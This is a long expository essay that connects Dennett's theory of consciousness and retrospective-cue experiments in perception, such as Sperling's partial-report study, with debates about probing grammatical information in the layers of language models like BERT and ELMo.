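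If steering behaviour is enough for consciousness, the theory will count too much as conscious. David Rosenthal's *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness* (2025) describes Helen, a monkey whose primary visual cortex researchers removed in the 1960s. After a period of adjustment she could walk round obstacles, pick up tiny objects and catch flies in midair. People with damage to this region report seeing nothing in the affected part of the visual field, but when pressed to guess about objects there they are typically right more than 80 per cent of the time. Rosenthal infers that Helen's vision was unconscious, even though it guided her actions. The inference from people to monkeys isn't certain, because the only person known to have lost conscious vision as completely as Helen supposedly did can also avoid obstacles, but not fluently. Still, the case makes it hard to hold that influence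 over action is sufficient for consciousness.

Dennett can reply that the kind of influence matters. He mentions an experiment in which Debner and Jacoby flashed a word, masked it, and then gave people the beginning of a word to complete with anything except the flashed word. People who were aware of the flashed word could follow the instruction. When the flash was too brief for awareness, they used the forbidden word more often than they otherwise would have. The word influenced people either way, but only those who were aware of it could use it for a purpose of their own. For the driver, this suggests asking whether information about the passing cars was available for purposes other than driving. But the driver had no other purpose at the time, so the answer again depends on what would have happened if something had prompted one.

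The change from probes to fame also weakens the claim about probes. How much influence the second stroke had, and when, is a fact about the listener's brain whether or not anyone asks. Wondering how many strokes there have been can give the earlier strokes influence. The probe then helps make the strokes conscious, which is relativity by disturbance. The constitutive claim survives only in a weaker form, that nothing determines exactly how much influence a stroke needs to be conscious.

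### The missing steps, and who asks the question

The philosopher Kathleen Akins argued in 1996 that Dennett's premises are mostly modest but his conclusions are radical, and that it is hard to see how the conclusions follow. His premises are the Multiple Drafts model's claims about how the brain registers contents, edits them and produces narratives when probed. Akins thought these hypotheses were vague and probably false, but not strange. Dennett concludes from them, among other things, that conscious events have no determinate time and that there is no difference between how an experience seems and how it is.

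Akins set out to supply the missing steps. One way to do this is through binding, the process that puts separately registered features together. A person experiences a unified scene, such as one clock striking four times, but the brain's separate content-fixations don't have to form such a scene until the person needs to do or say something. If it takes a probe to make the brain bind some of them together, then probes are necessary for experience, and there is no experience for the facts to be about until a probe occurs. On this reading, the listener's brain had registered three sounds but did not represent them as a series of three until the question was asked.

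This addition makes the argument much easier to follow, but the argument now supports a different conclusion. If experience requires binding and the brain had bound nothing before the fourth stroke, then it is a definite fact that the listener had no experience of the clock until then, and the probe produced the experience. The added premise is also empirical. If the brain binds sounds into a series without prompting, as it may well do when someone follows a tune, the argument fails.

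Thijs Heijmeskamp argued in a 2015 critique that Dennett says probes turn the first three strokes into an experience but doesn't explain how. Nobody questions the listener, so something in the brain must trigger a probe, and Dennett doesn't say what. Nor does he explain how a probe selects fragments and makes the result consistent. Heijmeskamp concluded that the probes have the very abilities the theory was supposed to explain, so Dennett removed the inner spectator but still needs an inner drafter. Heijmeskamp doesn't offer an alternative description of the first three strokes.

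Dennett has a partial answer. He has no objection to inner agents, provided that each is more stupid than the person they make up, so that simple machines can do the jobs at the lowest level. He also says that a content that gains influence changes the competition for whatever follows, and that a series of such contents can act for a time like an executive. So the fourth stroke might gain influence because the listener has reached the end of a paragraph, and its success might then favour the traces of similar recent sounds, without any inner agent having to decide to ask about them.

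This is only a sketch, and it doesn't predict whether the listener will notice the third stroke or the fifth. It also gives probes a less special role. If anything that shifts the competition can do what a probe does, then the competition explains what the listener notices, and "relative to a probe" means little more than "depending on what happens next in the brain". Heijmeskamp therefore seems right to doubt whether the notion of a probe explains anything, even if his charge that it brings back the inner spectator is too strong.

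### Rosenthal's alternative

Rosenthal thinks Dennett is close to the truth but has mistaken the evidence of consciousness for consciousness itself. Reports are good evidence that a state is conscious because they express the person's awareness of being in that state. But a person can have that awareness without reporting anything. Rosenthal maintains that the overwhelming majority of conscious states have no effect on behaviour, and that most are too fleeting to affect even memory.

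Dennett had already replied to an earlier version of this point. He doubts that people would notice if the faint sounds and glimpses at the edges of their experience were missing, although they feel sure these are there because they think they would notice. Experiments by Grimes and by Rensink and colleagues showed that people can miss huge changes in a scene, and people with Anton's syndrome have gone completely blind without yet realising it. Also, if someone has no inkling of an experience, it is as inaccessible to them as to any scientist, so introspection can't be the reason for believing in it.

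Rosenthal's other objection is that two parts of Dennett's philosophy conflict. One is the intentional stance, the practice of explaining what someone does by ascribing the beliefs and desires that would make it rational. This often works for states that people don't know they are in. For example, a man may sincerely deny that he wants a promotion when nothing else explains how he spends his evenings. The other is first-person operationalism. *Seeming to Seem* (Rosenthal, 2018) argues that it denies that a person is in such a mental state unless he believes he is. Dennett does accept that the brain holds contents that aren't conscious, but he treats them as mere drafts, below the level of the mental. That seems wrong for the man's ambition, which may guide him for years. According to Rosenthal, Dennett has acknowledged the conflict.

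Rosenthal's remedy is the higher-order-thought theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought that they are in it. That thought is itself rarely conscious. The theory keeps Dennett's idea that a person is conscious of something only if they in some way believe it, but it also allows for unconscious states that are fully mental. It doesn't bring back the Cartesian Theater, because each conscious state has its own higher-order thought and these thoughts need not all occur in one place.

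This theory allows two accounts of the first three strokes. If the listener had even a dim thought of hearing something as each stroke sounded, they heard the strokes consciously but inattentively, which is how Rosenthal regards the driver's perception of the road. If they had no such thought, they heard the strokes unconsciously, and a thought at the fourth stroke made them aware of having heard the earlier ones. One of these accounts is true whatever anyone asks, so the relativity is only relativity of access.

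Rosenthal believes that the same approach can in principle settle Dennett's puzzles about timing, including the choice between Orwellian and Stalinesque revision, because researchers could find out whether the brain revised a content before or after the higher-order thought began. Dennett can raise his question again about the thought. If a thought of hearing something occurred briefly at the second stroke and affected nothing, it is unclear why it should make the listener conscious of the stroke when the equally brief trace of the sound did not. Rosenthal would answer that the thought is about the listener's own hearing and the trace is not. This difference is real, but he and Dennett disagree about whether it can explain why the listener would be conscious of the stroke.

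Even if Rosenthal is right about what consciousness is, the higher-order thought would be hard to find. He grants that researchers can't use brain recordings to date a psychological event unless they have an independent way to tell when such events occur. The best evidence for higher-order thoughts is what people report, but asking the listener for a report at the second stroke could easily produce the thought the researcher was looking for.

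## Cues shown after the picture has gone

Nobody chooses when the listener in the clock case asks herself about the strokes, but in Sperling's (1960) *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, the experimenter chose when to ask. Sperling began with the old puzzle that people who glimpse a card full of letters can name only four or five, yet insist that they saw more than they can remember. Asking them what they saw doesn't test this, because the question covers the letters they have forgotten as well as those they remember.

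### Sperling's tones

Sperling showed five trained observers cards with up to twelve letters and digits for 50 ms. When he asked them to report everything on a twelve-symbol card, which had three rows of four, they got 4.3 symbols right on average. Exposure times from 15 to 500 ms made no consistent difference to how many letters people could report, so the short exposure didn't explain the limit.

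Sperling then asked for only one row. As the light went off, a high, middle or low tone told the observers whether to write down the top, middle or bottom row. They didn't know in advance which tone would sound, so he treated their answers as a random sample of everything they could have reported. They got about three of the four symbols right. He multiplied their score by the three rows and estimated that 9.1 of the twelve symbols were available just after the card had gone.

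The advantage faded quickly. When the tone came one second after the card, the observers got only 38 per cent of the row right. That is equivalent to between four and five symbols on the whole card, hardly more than when they tried to report everything.

The tone is a probe in Dennett's sense, because it signals what people should report. For stored information, the result is relativity of access. Nothing in the observer's brain could predict which tone was coming, so information about all three rows must have outlasted the card, and the tone determined which part of it people wrote down before the rest faded.

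The procedure also caused some disturbance, which began before the tone. Sperling kept the delay the same for several trials in a row, so the observers knew how long they would wait. One observer said that when the delay was longer than 150 ms, he stopped attending equally to both rows of an eight-letter card and gambled on one. At short delays he made 19 errors in the top row and 21 in the bottom row, but at longer delays he made 4 and 26. Sperling changed to larger cards, which made gambling less worthwhile, and later told observers, "Do not read the card until you hear the tone."

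### Whether the rows add up

Whether the observers also *experienced* nine letters is a different question. Ned Block, who objected to Dennett and Kinsbourne that there is more to experience than what people judge, thinks they did. He holds that the observer consciously sees almost all the letters, and that the tone only determines which of them enter the small, more durable memory that reports depend on. He describes this as experience overflowing what people can access.

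The philosopher Ian Phillips (2011), in *Attention and Iconic Memory*, accepts that an observer who correctly names three letters from the top row has experienced those letters. With a low tone, the same observer would have named letters from the bottom row. To conclude that the observer experienced both rows, Block has to assume that the observer's experience of the bottom row would have been the same whichever tone sounded. Phillips rejects this assumption, even though the letters have gone by the time the tone starts, because of postdictive effects such as the illusory motion between two flashes.

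One of Phillips's examples comes from patients with a restricted blood supply to the brain's hearing centres. Most people hear a pure tone as a tone if it lasts at least 8 to 10 ms, and as a click if it is shorter. These patients need hundreds of milliseconds. One of them might hear a 400 ms burst as noise but a 500 ms burst as a tone from the beginning, and no patient ever reported that the sound changed partway through. Phillips suggests that Sperling's tone similarly helps to determine which letters the observer experiences. If so, the reports of different rows can't be added together, because each describes an experience that the tone helped to shape.

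Phillips doesn't dispute that information about nine or more letters survives for a moment, but he denies that Sperling's experiment shows this information to be conscious. He also argues that the usual account can't explain what observers consciously attend to when the tone directs them to a row that is no longer there.

The patients described the burst after it had ended, so a defender of Block could say that they heard 400 ms of noise and then lost all memory of it. This is the Orwellian explanation from colour phi, and Phillips's example doesn't rule it out. It doesn't need to, because Block's argument requires the experience to be the same whichever tone sounds, and Phillips only has to show that nobody has established this. I think his objection succeeds against the argument from adding rows, but it doesn't show that the observers failed to see the other letters.

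### A single faint patch

Nobody can hold twelve symbols in memory, so what people saw may differ from what they could report. Sergent, Wyart and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Cueing Attention after the Stimulus Is Gone Can Retrospectively Trigger Conscious Perception* by using a single patch of stripes so faint that people often missed it.

The Mind Hacks blog post *A retrospective editing of consciousness* (2013) describes the procedure. Participants stared at the centre of a screen with an empty circle on either side. Stripes filled one circle for 50 ms. One of the circles also dimmed, at some time between 400 ms before the stripes and 400 ms after them, which drew attention to that side. The participants then had to say which way the stripes pointed.

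Drawing attention to the correct side 100 to 400 ms after the stripes still made people much better at detecting them and judging their orientation. People also rated the stripes as more visible. Lucky guesses can't easily explain these results, because the dimming carried no information about orientation, and the detection measure compared correct detections with false alarms, so people couldn't improve their score just by saying "yes" more often.

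The cue might still have kept a faint experience from blurring in memory instead of producing a new one. Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, tested this with 17 people, who turned a second patch until it matched the stripes they remembered. Before they answered, a marker showed them which side the stripes had been on. If *x* is the error in someone's answer, the model that fitted best gives its probability as

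*p*(*x*) = *P*/2π + (1 − *P*) *f*(*x*).

Here *P* is the proportion of trials on which the person guesses, so that every error is equally likely, and *f* is a bell-shaped curve centred on the correct orientation. A cue that prevents blurring should make *f* narrower. A cue that lets the person see stripes they would otherwise have missed should lower *P*.

Without any cue, people guessed on about 45 per cent of trials. *P* was lower with a cue on the correct side than with one on the wrong side, even when the cue came 400 ms after the stripes, though the effect was then about a third of its size at 100 ms. The width of *f* did not reliably change. Thibault and colleagues conclude that the cue makes people consciously see stripes they would otherwise have missed, and that it may do the same for Sperling's letters. That would undermine Block's argument in the way Phillips suggested.

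Their result counts against gradual blurring. But an experience might also disappear from memory all at once, leaving the person to guess. A cue that prevented this would lower *P* without narrowing *f*. Thibault and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that someone who can't report a single patch less than a second later never saw it. Block's defenders can reject this assumption, particularly for such a faint patch.

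The experiments show that an event between the stimulus and the probe can change the response to the probe. The event here is the dimming of a circle, which isn't a probe in Dennett's sense because people answer the same question wherever and whenever it dims. The effect on reports and visibility ratings is close to relativity by disturbance. It is relativity by disturbance for experience as well only if people hadn't seen the stripes before the circle dimmed.

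### Rescuing words, and a tone that mostly failed

A related experiment tested whether a spoken cue could help people consciously detect and recognize a written word after a mask had disrupted the brain's record of how it looked. Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026), in *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace*, flashed a French word for 12 to 48 ms among strings of meaningless symbols. About a quarter of a second later, people heard a word that was either related to it, as "porcupine" is to "hedgehog", or unrelated. They then named the flashed word, said whether it was in capitals, and rated its visibility.

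Related words helped people name the flashed word and tell whether a word had appeared at all, mainly at the longer flash durations. They didn't help people say whether the word was in capitals or, in another version, whether it had appeared above or below the centre.

Someone who hears "porcupine" may guess "hedgehog" without having seen it. To estimate how often this happened, Rimsky Robert and colleagues counted the trials on which people heard a word unrelated to the one shown and named something associated with what they heard. They then corrected the scores. People might also have glimpsed a few letters, such as "edg", and used the spoken word to work out the rest. If so, they should usually have known whether the letters were capitals. In the first experiment, when people named the word correctly, they were also right about the capitals 92.9 per cent of the time after an unrelated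 word and 86.3 per cent after a related one.

The order of cue and flash also mattered in further experiments with 72 new people, who heard either the flashed word or a meaningless sound. Hearing the word before the flash improved both detection and judgements about capitals, but hearing it afterwards improved only detection. Rimsky Robert and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes caught a few letters whichever cue they heard, but this alone wouldn't explain why the order made a difference.

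These results are hard to explain if a late cue merely selects from a rich visual experience, because one would then expect people to report the word's look along with its meaning. Block's defenders could answer that people briefly saw the whole word, and that the mask then destroyed their memory of its look but not of its meaning. The spoken word may also have made the meaning feel familiar, and people may have mistaken this familiarity for having seen something. The cue clearly changed the content people could report, so the experiment supports relativity by disturbance at least for reports.

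In *Retro-cue alerting effects on conscious perception across different levels of target visibility*, Rodríguez-San Esteban, Capizzi and colleagues (2026) used a cue that carried almost no information about the target. They showed a faint patch in the centre of the screen and played a tone that indicated neither the patch's location nor its orientation. Each of the four experiments had 35 participants. Tones before the patch made people report seeing it more often. In the three experiments where people saw the patch about half the time, tones after it had no reliable effect. In the fourth, where people saw the patch about three-quarters of the time, a tone 200 ms afterwards increased reports of seeing it, but a tone 400 ms afterwards didn't.

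This one positive result is weak evidence that the tone changed what people saw. Late tones did not reliably improve the measure that accounts for false alarms, and a direct comparison couldn't confirm that the benefit depended on visibility. Rodríguez-San Esteban and colleagues say the tone may only have made people more confident, or more willing to report a patch they had partly seen. The contrast with the earlier experiments suggests that a late cue works mainly by directing attention to a particular place or meaning, and that increasing alertness alone does little.

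Earlier experiments fit that suggestion. *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception* (Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues, 2024) reports that late cues to a target's location helped people detect it even when no prompt to respond followed the cue, so the effect doesn't depend on people having to hold the target in memory until a prompt. These cues mattered more when the target was harder to see, whereas the late tone helped, if at all, only when the patch was easier to see, so the two kinds of cue may work differently.

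Sounds can also direct attention to a place. *Retrospective auditory cues can improve detection of near-threshold visual targets*, published in 2019, reports that a sound played after a faint target, on the same side, helped people detect it. People also responded faster, although the experimenters had expected slower responses because they thought conscious processing would start later.

The study closest to Dennett's striking clock example is *Retrospective Cueing Mediates Flexible Conscious Access to Past Spoken Words*, from 2023. People heard a different stream of sound in each ear and attended to one of them for a task. Drawing their attention to the side where a word had already played could make them aware of a word they would otherwise have missed. Like the clock's first strokes, the word had sounded while they were busy with something else. The outside cue has the same role as the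 listener's own question in Dennett's example.

### What would favour one reading

Suppose a high tone sounds and the observer names three letters from the top row. Block holds that the observer also saw particular letters in the bottom row. If Phillips's alternative is right, the observer may never have experienced them as those letters. Both accept that the bottom-row letters left a trace, and that the observer could have named most of them if a low tone had sounded instead.

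Dennett would say there is no further fact to disagree about, for the reason he gives when discussing colour phi. His first-person operationalism also makes him reluctant to count letters the observer can't name as experienced. But observers believe they saw more letters than they named, and Dennett takes such beliefs seriously. He could accept that they experienced a card full of letters without accepting that their experience settled which letters these were.

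The dispute goes beyond the one about colour phi because it concerns letters that nobody asks about and that the observer soon forgets. If Block is right, the relativity in Sperling's experiment is relativity of access to an experience that was already there. If Phillips's alternative is right, it is relativity by disturbance, because the tone helps to produce the experience. If Dennett is right, the relativity is constitutive, at least for letters in the uncued rows.

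Brain recordings could help, but only if the two sides agreed beforehand on what to look for. Rodríguez-San Esteban and colleagues contrast Block's view with the global workspace theory, according to which a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely through a network that includes frontal and parietal regions. On that theory, the trace of a missed patch is unconscious until a cue helps the brain broadcast it. Block instead associates experience with activity in sensory areas towards the back of the brain. If researchers found strong activity at the back and no broadcast on trials where people missed the patch, the result would fit both Block's view that people saw the patch but couldn't access it and the workspace theorists' view that they never saw it.

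As with property K, it would be more useful to start with a signal found in easy cases, such as when a letter stays in view for several seconds. If this signal were present for all three rows before the tone, and equally strong whichever tone followed, that would favour Block. If it appeared only after the tone, and only for the row the tone called for, that would favour Phillips. Dennett's position would gain support if there were several such signals and only some of them were present between the card and the tone.

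Jones, Pincham and colleagues (2020), in *Fleeting Perceptual Experience and the Possibility of Recalling Without Seeing*, point out that even if report and experience could each vary without the other in behaviour, this would not conclusively show that different brain processes underlie them.

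## Grammar in the layers of BERT

Researchers can record everything in a language model as it runs, whereas nobody can go back and do this for an observer's brain between Sperling's card and his tone. Researchers have still given conflicting answers about which layer of a language model represents grammar.

Most of the early answers concern BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT was trained to fill in missing words rather than to write text, so its attention steps can use the words on both sides of a gap. The smaller version has 12 layers and the larger one has 24. Both are much smaller than current models, and most new work on grammar is about models that write text. But the arguments over method that BERT prompted still apply whenever someone trains a probe.

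### One probe for every layer

Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, for each stage of several image networks. One of these networks, ResNet-50, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A probe on the input image chose the wrong category 99 per cent of the time. The error was 94 per cent after the first of sixteen blocks of layers and 31 per cent after the last. The error fell at every step but one.

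Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so it can lose information about the category but never add any, even though the network appears to gather it along the way. This result is called the data processing inequality. Alain and Bengio illustrated the difference between containing information and making it usable with two forms of one photograph of a lion. A printout of the file's raw code contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would help someone escape the lion in time. Their probes measured how far each layer had put the information into a form that a linear classifier could use.

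A network can do some of this before training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the probes' error from 8 to 2 per cent.

### An ordered pipeline

Older language software first labelled each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on), then worked out the structure of the sentence, and then aspects of its meaning, such as who did what to whom. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order. In each of their eight labelling tasks, a classifier predicted a label, such as "verb", from BERT's activations for one or two stretches of a sentence.

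"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" locates each task in two ways. The first method trains a classifier on a weighted average of all the layers and learns the weights during training. The weights *s*(*l*) add up to one, so the sum of *l* × *s*(*l*) over all layers gives the average depth of the layers the classifier used. The second method trains a series of classifiers. The first classifier reads only layer 0, which encodes the word fragments without context, the next reads layers 0 and 1, and so on. This method measures how much each extra layer improves the score.

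Both methods gave the traditional order: part of speech, then phrases, then grammatical links between words, then the roles of the participants, and finally coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing). But the depths differed. In the 24-layer model, the improvements for many tasks were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20.

Tenney and colleagues think the improvements came early because a classifier can guess many labels from superficial cues. In one set of texts, the classifier got 89 per cent of the part-of-speech labels right at layer 0. Harder cases need more context and therefore more layers. The first method therefore finds the layers a classifier relies on most when it can use all of them, and the second finds the layers by which it can already label most examples correctly. Either set of layers could reasonably count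 as the place where BERT represents part of speech.

The order also held only on average. In one sentence, a baseball player "smoked toronto in the playoffs". The classifiers for the early layers of the smaller BERT labelled "toronto" as a place. After the classifiers for a different task had identified "toronto" as what was "smoked", the label changed to "organisation", meaning the team.

Each label came from a separate classifier that had to output one. With little context, a classifier will label Toronto a place because it usually is one. The early label may therefore reflect what the classifier learned about Toronto in general. Although the change in labels looks like the revision of one of Dennett's drafts, BERT need not have first represented Toronto as a place in this sentence and then revised that representation.

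### Doubts about the order

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the experiment with a Dutch version of BERT and a multilingual one. They found roughly the same order, but the most useful layers came consistently earlier in the multilingual model.

They also compared probes that read a single layer with probes that read that layer and all earlier ones. Sometimes adding a layer improved the second kind of probe even though a probe on that layer alone did worse than one on the previous layer. The added layer had evidently made some information easier to read and other information harder.

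De Vries and colleagues examined the 1,720 words that at least one of their 26 single-layer probes had assigned the wrong part of speech. Nouns could be identified from early layers. Accuracy on verbs kept improving for several more layers, while accuracy on adjectives and adverbs fell towards the final layers. A single best layer for part of speech is therefore an average over words whose accuracy changes differently across layers.

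*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu et al., 2022) goes further and argues that the evidence for a separation by layer is inconclusive. Its probe also took account of a word's position in the sentence, and it picked up stronger regularities than those tied to depth.

### Control tasks

A probe that labels nouns and verbs correctly may have learned to do so during its own training. Most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify each word can memorise its usual label.

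Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, which it kept in every sentence. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising words and memorising their labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

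They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers that take context into account. On the first layer, a linear probe labelled 97.2 per cent of words with the correct part of speech and 71.2 per cent with the correct random label, so its selectivity was 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3 per cent of the parts of speech and 92.8 per cent of the random labels right, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

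Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The table gives accuracy in per cent and selectivity in percentage points. In the second task, the probe had to find which word each word depends on grammatically. The simplest probe for this task was bilinear, the equivalent of a linear probe when the input is a pair of words.

| Task and probe | Accuracy, layer 1 | Accuracy, layer 2 | Selectivity, layer 1 | Selectivity, layer 2 |
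|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 96.6 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Part of speech, small neural network | 97.3 | 97.0 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| Grammatical links, bilinear | 89.7 | 84.5 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Grammatical links, small neural network | 92.5 | 89.5 | −1.0 | 1.4 |

Layer 1 is more accurate in every row, but layer 2 is more selective in all rows except the third. So the more selective layer for grammatical links also depends on the type of probe. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from layer 1, which lets probes there rely more on memorization. They didn't conclude that layer 2 was better. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

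The reversal comes mostly from the control task. For the linear probe, the two layers differ by only 0.6 points in accuracy on the real labels, but by 6.0 points on the random ones. Selectivity therefore depends on how easily a probe can identify the word as well as its part of speech. A layer can score well simply because words are hard to identify from it, and it isn't obvious that such a layer represents grammar better.

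Others have criticised the random labels themselves. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting the model predicted 74.48 per cent of the random labels correctly. It was the least selective probe in the comparison on Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. This may be because the model's activations help with the control task, which is supposed to depend on the probe alone.

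### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the attempt to separate what a representation contains from what a probe has learned. They treated probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *T* be a word's grammatical label and *R* its representation. Then

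I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains for an ideal observer who has seen the representation. A real probe is never better than ideal, so it can only underestimate the information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. They saw no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since learning a language also involves memorising words.

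They then argue that BERT's activations can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does, because the activations are calculated from it. The activations can't contain less either, unless two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is extremely unlikely. Otherwise, someone with unlimited computing power could work back from the activations to the sentence. So the activations and the sentence contain the same amount of information about grammar, and on this measure, looking for grammar inside BERT tells us about the language but not about BERT.

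Their experiments in eleven languages fit this conclusion awkwardly. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. BERT provided more information about part of speech in only five languages, and for grammatical links its advantage was at most 12 per cent. In several languages the estimated advantage was negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues explained that even powerful probes can't extract everything from limited training data. They accepted that BERT might make grammar easier to extract, and urged researchers to find an exact measure of that ease.

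Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, replied that mutual information was never the goal. An encrypted document and its plain text carry the same information about the document's topic, but anyone who wants to know the topic would rather have the plain text. BERT may similarly make a sentence's grammar easier to extract. The reply seems right, and Alain and Bengio made the same point with the lion. But accepting it means giving up the idea that a layer contains an amount of grammar that doesn't depend on how anyone reads it.

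### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced an exact measure, which defines information relative to a family V of permitted readers. A reader is a function that takes an input, such as an activation, and assigns a probability to each possible answer. V might contain all linear classifiers, or all neural networks of a certain size.

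H_V(Y | X) is the average cost of predicting Y from X with the best reader in the family, where a reader that gave the correct answer a probability *p* pays −log₂ *p* bits. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average cost when the readers see no input. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family of functions, computation can create usable information, as decryption does for someone who can read English but can't break codes.

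A small example shows how this affects the question about layers. Suppose layer 1 holds two independent bits, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The target Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 only if exactly one of them is 1. A reader given no input can do no better than assign each answer a probability of ½. Its expected log loss is then 1 bit, so H_V(Y | ∅) = 1.

Take the linear readers first. Each computes a score *z* = *a*A + *b*B + *c* and gives "Y = 1" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). There are four equally likely cases:

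| A | B | Y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | *c* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *b* + *c* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *a* + *c* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* + *c* |

A good reader would have low scores in the first and last rows and high scores in the middle two. But the first and last scores add up to *a* + *b* + 2*c*, and so do the middle two, so no choice of *a*, *b* and *c* can lower one total without lowering the other.

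To measure this in bits, let L(*z*) = log₂(1 + e^*z*). The loss is L(*z*) when Y is 0 and L(−*z*) when Y is 1. The graph of L curves upwards, so the average of L over several numbers is never less than L of their average. The four inputs to L are *c*, −(*b* + *c*), −(*a* + *c*) and *a* + *b* + *c*, whose average is 0. The average loss is therefore at least L(0) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A reader reaches this minimum when *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero, which means it ignores the layer. So H_V(Y | X) = 1, and the linear readers gain 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

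Now suppose the readers are small neural networks with two hidden units. In one such network, the first unit computes *h* = max(0, A + B) and the second computes *g* = max(0, A + B − 1). In the four rows of the table, *h* − 2*g* equals 0, 1, 1 and 0, which matches Y. If the network uses the score *k*(*h* − 2*g* − ½), its log loss is log₂(1 + e^(−*k*/2)) in each row. This is less than 0.0001 bits when *k* = 20, and it approaches zero as *k* grows. So H_V(Y | X) = 0, and these readers gain 1 bit.

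Layer 2 keeps A and B and adds a third bit, C, which is their exclusive-or. A linear reader can now use the score *k*(C − ½), which also brings its loss towards zero, so it gains 1 bit. The small neural network still gains 1 bit.

A researcher using linear probes would report that the exclusive-or first appears at layer 2, while a colleague using slightly more powerful probes would report layer 1. Both would be right, and neither would have changed the network by probing it. This is relativity of access, in which the answer depends on the probe used, but what each probe finds is true whether or not anyone trains it.

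Yet the question "At which layer does the exclusive-or appear?" has no answer until someone specifies which readers count. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative". This resembles Dennett's constitutive claim, but it is not surprising. Once the family of readers V is fixed, each layer has a definite amount of usable information, and a researcher who publishes these amounts for several families has left out nothing about how readable the layers are. By contrast, Dennett's opponents think that a complete list of a person's possible reports would still leave out what the person experienced.

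The readers that matter might be the model's own later layers, but what a probe can decode may differ from what the model uses. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports that removing part-of-speech information from BERT did the most harm at layer 11 in one test, although probes could decode that information at every layer.

### What the baseline changes

The result depends on the baseline as well as on V. Researchers often subtract the score of a probe that receives only the word, without its context. Hewitt and colleagues pointed out that this underrates a layer that has lost information available from the word alone but kept what the context adds. Their conditional probing gives the word to both probes and the layer to only one, so the difference in scores shows what the layer adds.

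For ELMo, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 2. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the gap but still leaves layer 1 ahead. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word fades, while the information from context remains. For named entities and sentiment, the choice of method made no difference.

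Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures ease of extraction differently. It counts the bits needed to send all the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. The count includes a description of the probe, so a complicated probe that has memorised thousands of words takes more bits to send than a simple rule. This makes the result less sensitive to the exact type of probe, but the researcher still has to choose a family of probes to search.

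### Results from newer models

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on transformers' ability to handle syntax, the structure of sentences. BERT accounts for 30 per cent of the results, or 58 per cent with its variants. Probing has declined since 2022, perhaps because researchers have become more aware of its limitations. More recent articles often examine how a model processes grammar, but only 19 per cent of all the articles used interventions.

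Later work partly supports the old pipeline. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that large models process syntax before meaning, and partially confirms it with linear methods. But we can't infer from the order of these two broad stages where any particular piece of grammar becomes readable.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear probes and small neural networks on every layer of 25 models, from BERT to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in six languages. They tested for inflection, such as past tense or plural, and for the base word, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, linear probes identified the inflection with about 90 to 100 per cent accuracy at every layer, so no single layer stands out as the place where models represent it. Accuracy for the base word started at 80 to 100 per cent and fell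 with depth. In Turkish, base-word accuracy fell from 95 to 25 per cent.

The small neural networks were usually slightly better at identifying the base word but less selective than the linear probes, so the choice between them depends on whether a researcher values accuracy or selectivity more. Selectivity for the base word was close to zero throughout, which Li and Subramani take as a sign that probes succeed mainly through superficial associations. But the low score may partly reflect how similar the two tasks are, since a word's form almost fixes its base word, just as it fixes its control label.

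A more powerful probe doesn't always find more. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks used as probes on models trained on artificial languages. The neural probe was slightly more accurate for one group of models, for example 96.9 per cent against 96.1, but generally worse for another, for example 52.5 per cent against 56.0. The exclusive-or example shows what can happen in principle, but in these models the information the probes could find was already nearly linear in form.

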